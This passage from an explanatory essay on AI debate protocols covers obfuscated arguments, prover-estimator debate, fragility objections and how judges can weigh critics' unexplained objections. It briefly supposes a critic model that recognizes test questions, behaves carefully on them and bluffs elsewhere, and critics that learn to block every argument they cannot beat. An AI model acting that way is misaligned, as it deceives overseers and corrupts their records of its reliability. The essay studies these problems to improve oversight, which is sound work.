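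Suppose an honest prover gives a sound proof of 1,000 steps, and a dishonest estimator claims that it fails. The estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being correct. Each estimate is then off by only 0.001, so the prover gains almost nothing by exposing the error. An honest estimator would give the same estimates for the obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases, and the estimator wins in both. In effect, the protocol accepts the claim "there is a mistake somewhere", but only against fragile arguments.

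Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, because the judge rejects a sound argument instead of accepting a false one. They suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in a language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step, and use probabilities for claims that rest on evidence.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it solved her original examples. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the protocol, she wrote that the difficulty had always been telling honest long arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge who only wants to avoid being fooled can already ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. But she thought the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

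The drug proposer could do this by citing several trials instead of a long chain of reasoning from one trial. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. But the judge must be able to tell whether the evidence is independent, because five trials that share a faulty database are little better than one. How often judges can spot this is an open question.

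A simpler protocol lets the critic object to the argument's fragility itself. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one part of it to examine. The critic can show fragility with a calculation based on how the parts fit together, without knowing which part is wrong or whether any part is. An honest critic who can't find the flaw can therefore still make an objection they can substantiate.

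Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim. If most of the studies don't support it, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong or misreported, so a critic who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If the proposer instead says that 50 of 99 support it, a single bad study would overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only one time in 50, so the critic would do better to object that the claim is too fragile.

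Repeatedly halving a long argument doesn't solve the problem. Each split has a ρ of only 2, so the critic can't object to it if the rules allow a ρ of 2. But after ten splits, the critic's chance of reaching the one wrong step is 1 in 1,024. A judge would need about 3,070 such debates for a 95% chance of catching the error, compared with 47 for an argument with two splits and a ρ of 4.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only source of truth is people's judgments of individual claims. So a cleverer debate rule of this kind seems unlikely to help critics of long, fragile arguments. A better protocol would have to use something else, such as information about how people reach those judgments.

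There has been little testing with real models. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed during training. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In one sample debate, the smaller claims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned almost every claim a probability near 50%.

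Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach. That may be right, but their experiments are weak evidence for it. The models were very small for 2026, and the largest trained for only 120 rounds. The experiments also didn't include any obfuscated arguments, so they didn't test whether the protocol serves its main purpose.

### Knowing more than one can tell

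Honest critics can also be unable to explain a flaw because their knowledge isn't stored as an argument. Barnes gives the example of a model that has learned a rule of thumb because it kept working during training. In principle, the model could justify the rule by listing every case where it worked, but it won't have kept a record of them. Similarly, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an approach to a new one will get messy, but be unable to justify this to a layperson.

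A critic who sees a flaw but cannot explain it may have what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognizing a face among a thousand others without being able to say how. He also noted that the police recovered some of this knowledge by letting witnesses choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A judge could similarly ask a stuck critic whether the problem lies in the figures, the comparison or the conclusion. Choosing may help an honest critic find the error, though a bluffer can also pick an option.

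Miranda Fricker describes a different obstacle in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Sometimes people can't explain what is wrong because their society doesn't yet have a concept for it. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted name for what had happened and gave "personal reasons" for leaving. The authorities turned her down. Other women had been through the same thing, and the group that formed around her case coined the term "sexual harassment".

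A rule against unexplained complaints would have penalized Wood for something that wasn't her fault. The comparison with AI critics is limited, because a language model has learned nearly all the words people have, and losing a debate isn't an injustice to it. But a capable model may have concepts its judges lack, and then a true objection could sound vague to them however well the model puts it.

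When a critic cannot explain a charge, the judge can still treat it as testimony and ask how reliable the critic has been. People leave a building when the smoke alarm goes off, even without knowing what set it off, because they have good reason to think such alarms work. A developer could measure a critic's reliability by testing it on questions with known answers. If 320 of the critic's 400 unexplained charges are right, the judge can take the next one, on a similar question, as about 80% likely to be true. Chance alone could make this estimate wrong by about four percentage points either way. If the record is only 20 right out of 25, the plausible range is much wider, from about 61% to 91%.

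The record is useful only if the critic behaves the same way when nobody knows the answer. A critic that can recognize test questions could be careful on those and bluff on the rest. Further training can also make an old record useless, especially if it rewards the critic for winning. When one model plays both sides, the record has to be about the charges the model makes as a critic. A record of its general accuracy doesn't help the judge, because the honest and dishonest debaters share it.

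A more basic problem is that developers need critics most on questions nobody can answer yet, and a critic's record on easier questions may not carry over. Fricker's work also suggests that people whom nobody believes rarely get the chance to build up a record, because no one checks what they say. A developer can avoid this with AI critics by checking a random sample of their criticisms, including ones that sound unconvincing.

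### What each remedy costs the judge

Several milder rules could replace a penalty, but they differ a good deal in how much work they give the judge. The table assumes that a critic suspects a mistake somewhere in a 1,000-step argument.

| Remedy | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|
| Partial credit for narrowing the flaw down to 50 steps | Check up to 50 steps |
| More time for the critic to find the flaw | Wait, then check one step |
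| A stated probability, scored later | Check all 1,000 steps in, say, one debate in 50, or 20 steps per debate on average |
| No credit and no deduction | Nothing |

Partial credit suits critics who have a rough idea of where the problem is. The credit should be small when the section they name is large, because a critic who names half of the argument will be right half the time by luck. A bluffer can also waste the judge's time on 50 good steps, so a small deduction for a wrong location may be sensible. Partial credit doesn't help when the argument is fully obfuscated, because the critic can't narrow down the location at all.

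Extra time helps a critic when the flaw can be found, and better tools can make flaws easier to find. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could recognize correct mathematical proofs and name the first wrong step in flawed ones. It did so for 72.3% of 350 olympiad-style problems. Accuracy rose to 81.4% when the paper's system broke the proofs into smaller pieces and checked some of the pieces in Lean, and on 200 university-level problems it rose from 75.0% to 84.5%. Some of this gain may come from recognizing correct proofs more often, but it suggests that better tools might help a critic who is now stuck. But no realistic amount of extra time would help an honest debater who needs the factors of RSA-2048.

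Sometimes the critic can't find the error because the proposer has left too much out. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets critics object that an answer is too obscure to check. The critic must name the gap, such as an undefined symbol or an unjustified major claim, and the two sides can clarify the dispute before the judges vote. This is a fair compromise for a critic who suspects an error in the missing part, since pointing out a gap is much easier than finding a mistake in something the proposer never wrote down.

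Stated probabilities let critics admit how unsure they are, but the scoring has to reward honest estimates. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the better forecast wins, a debater who says 99.99% will beat an honest one who says 98% in 98% of cases. They recommend a logarithmic score, like the one for the judges in the science-fiction debates. With base-2 logarithms, the overconfident debater gains about 0.03 points on the honest one when the claim is true but loses about 7.6 when it is false, for an average loss of 0.12 points. A critic who says "I think there is a 70% chance of an error, but I can't find it" would expect the highest score by giving their real estimate. The scores would also build a track record that makes later testimony useful. However, someone must eventually find out the truth in a random sample of debates.

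The simplest option is to withhold credit from the critic without subtracting any, but the result depends on what happens when the critic earns nothing. If the proposer then wins automatically, the proposer still earns full reward for an obfuscated argument. Marro and colleagues drop a case when the judges can't resolve it, so neither side wins. A debate could do this too, but not just because the critic alleges an unspecified mistake, or critics would learn to block every argument they can't beat. It would be better to drop the case when the argument is both too fragile and too long for the judge to check, which the judge can establish without relying on the critic's claim.
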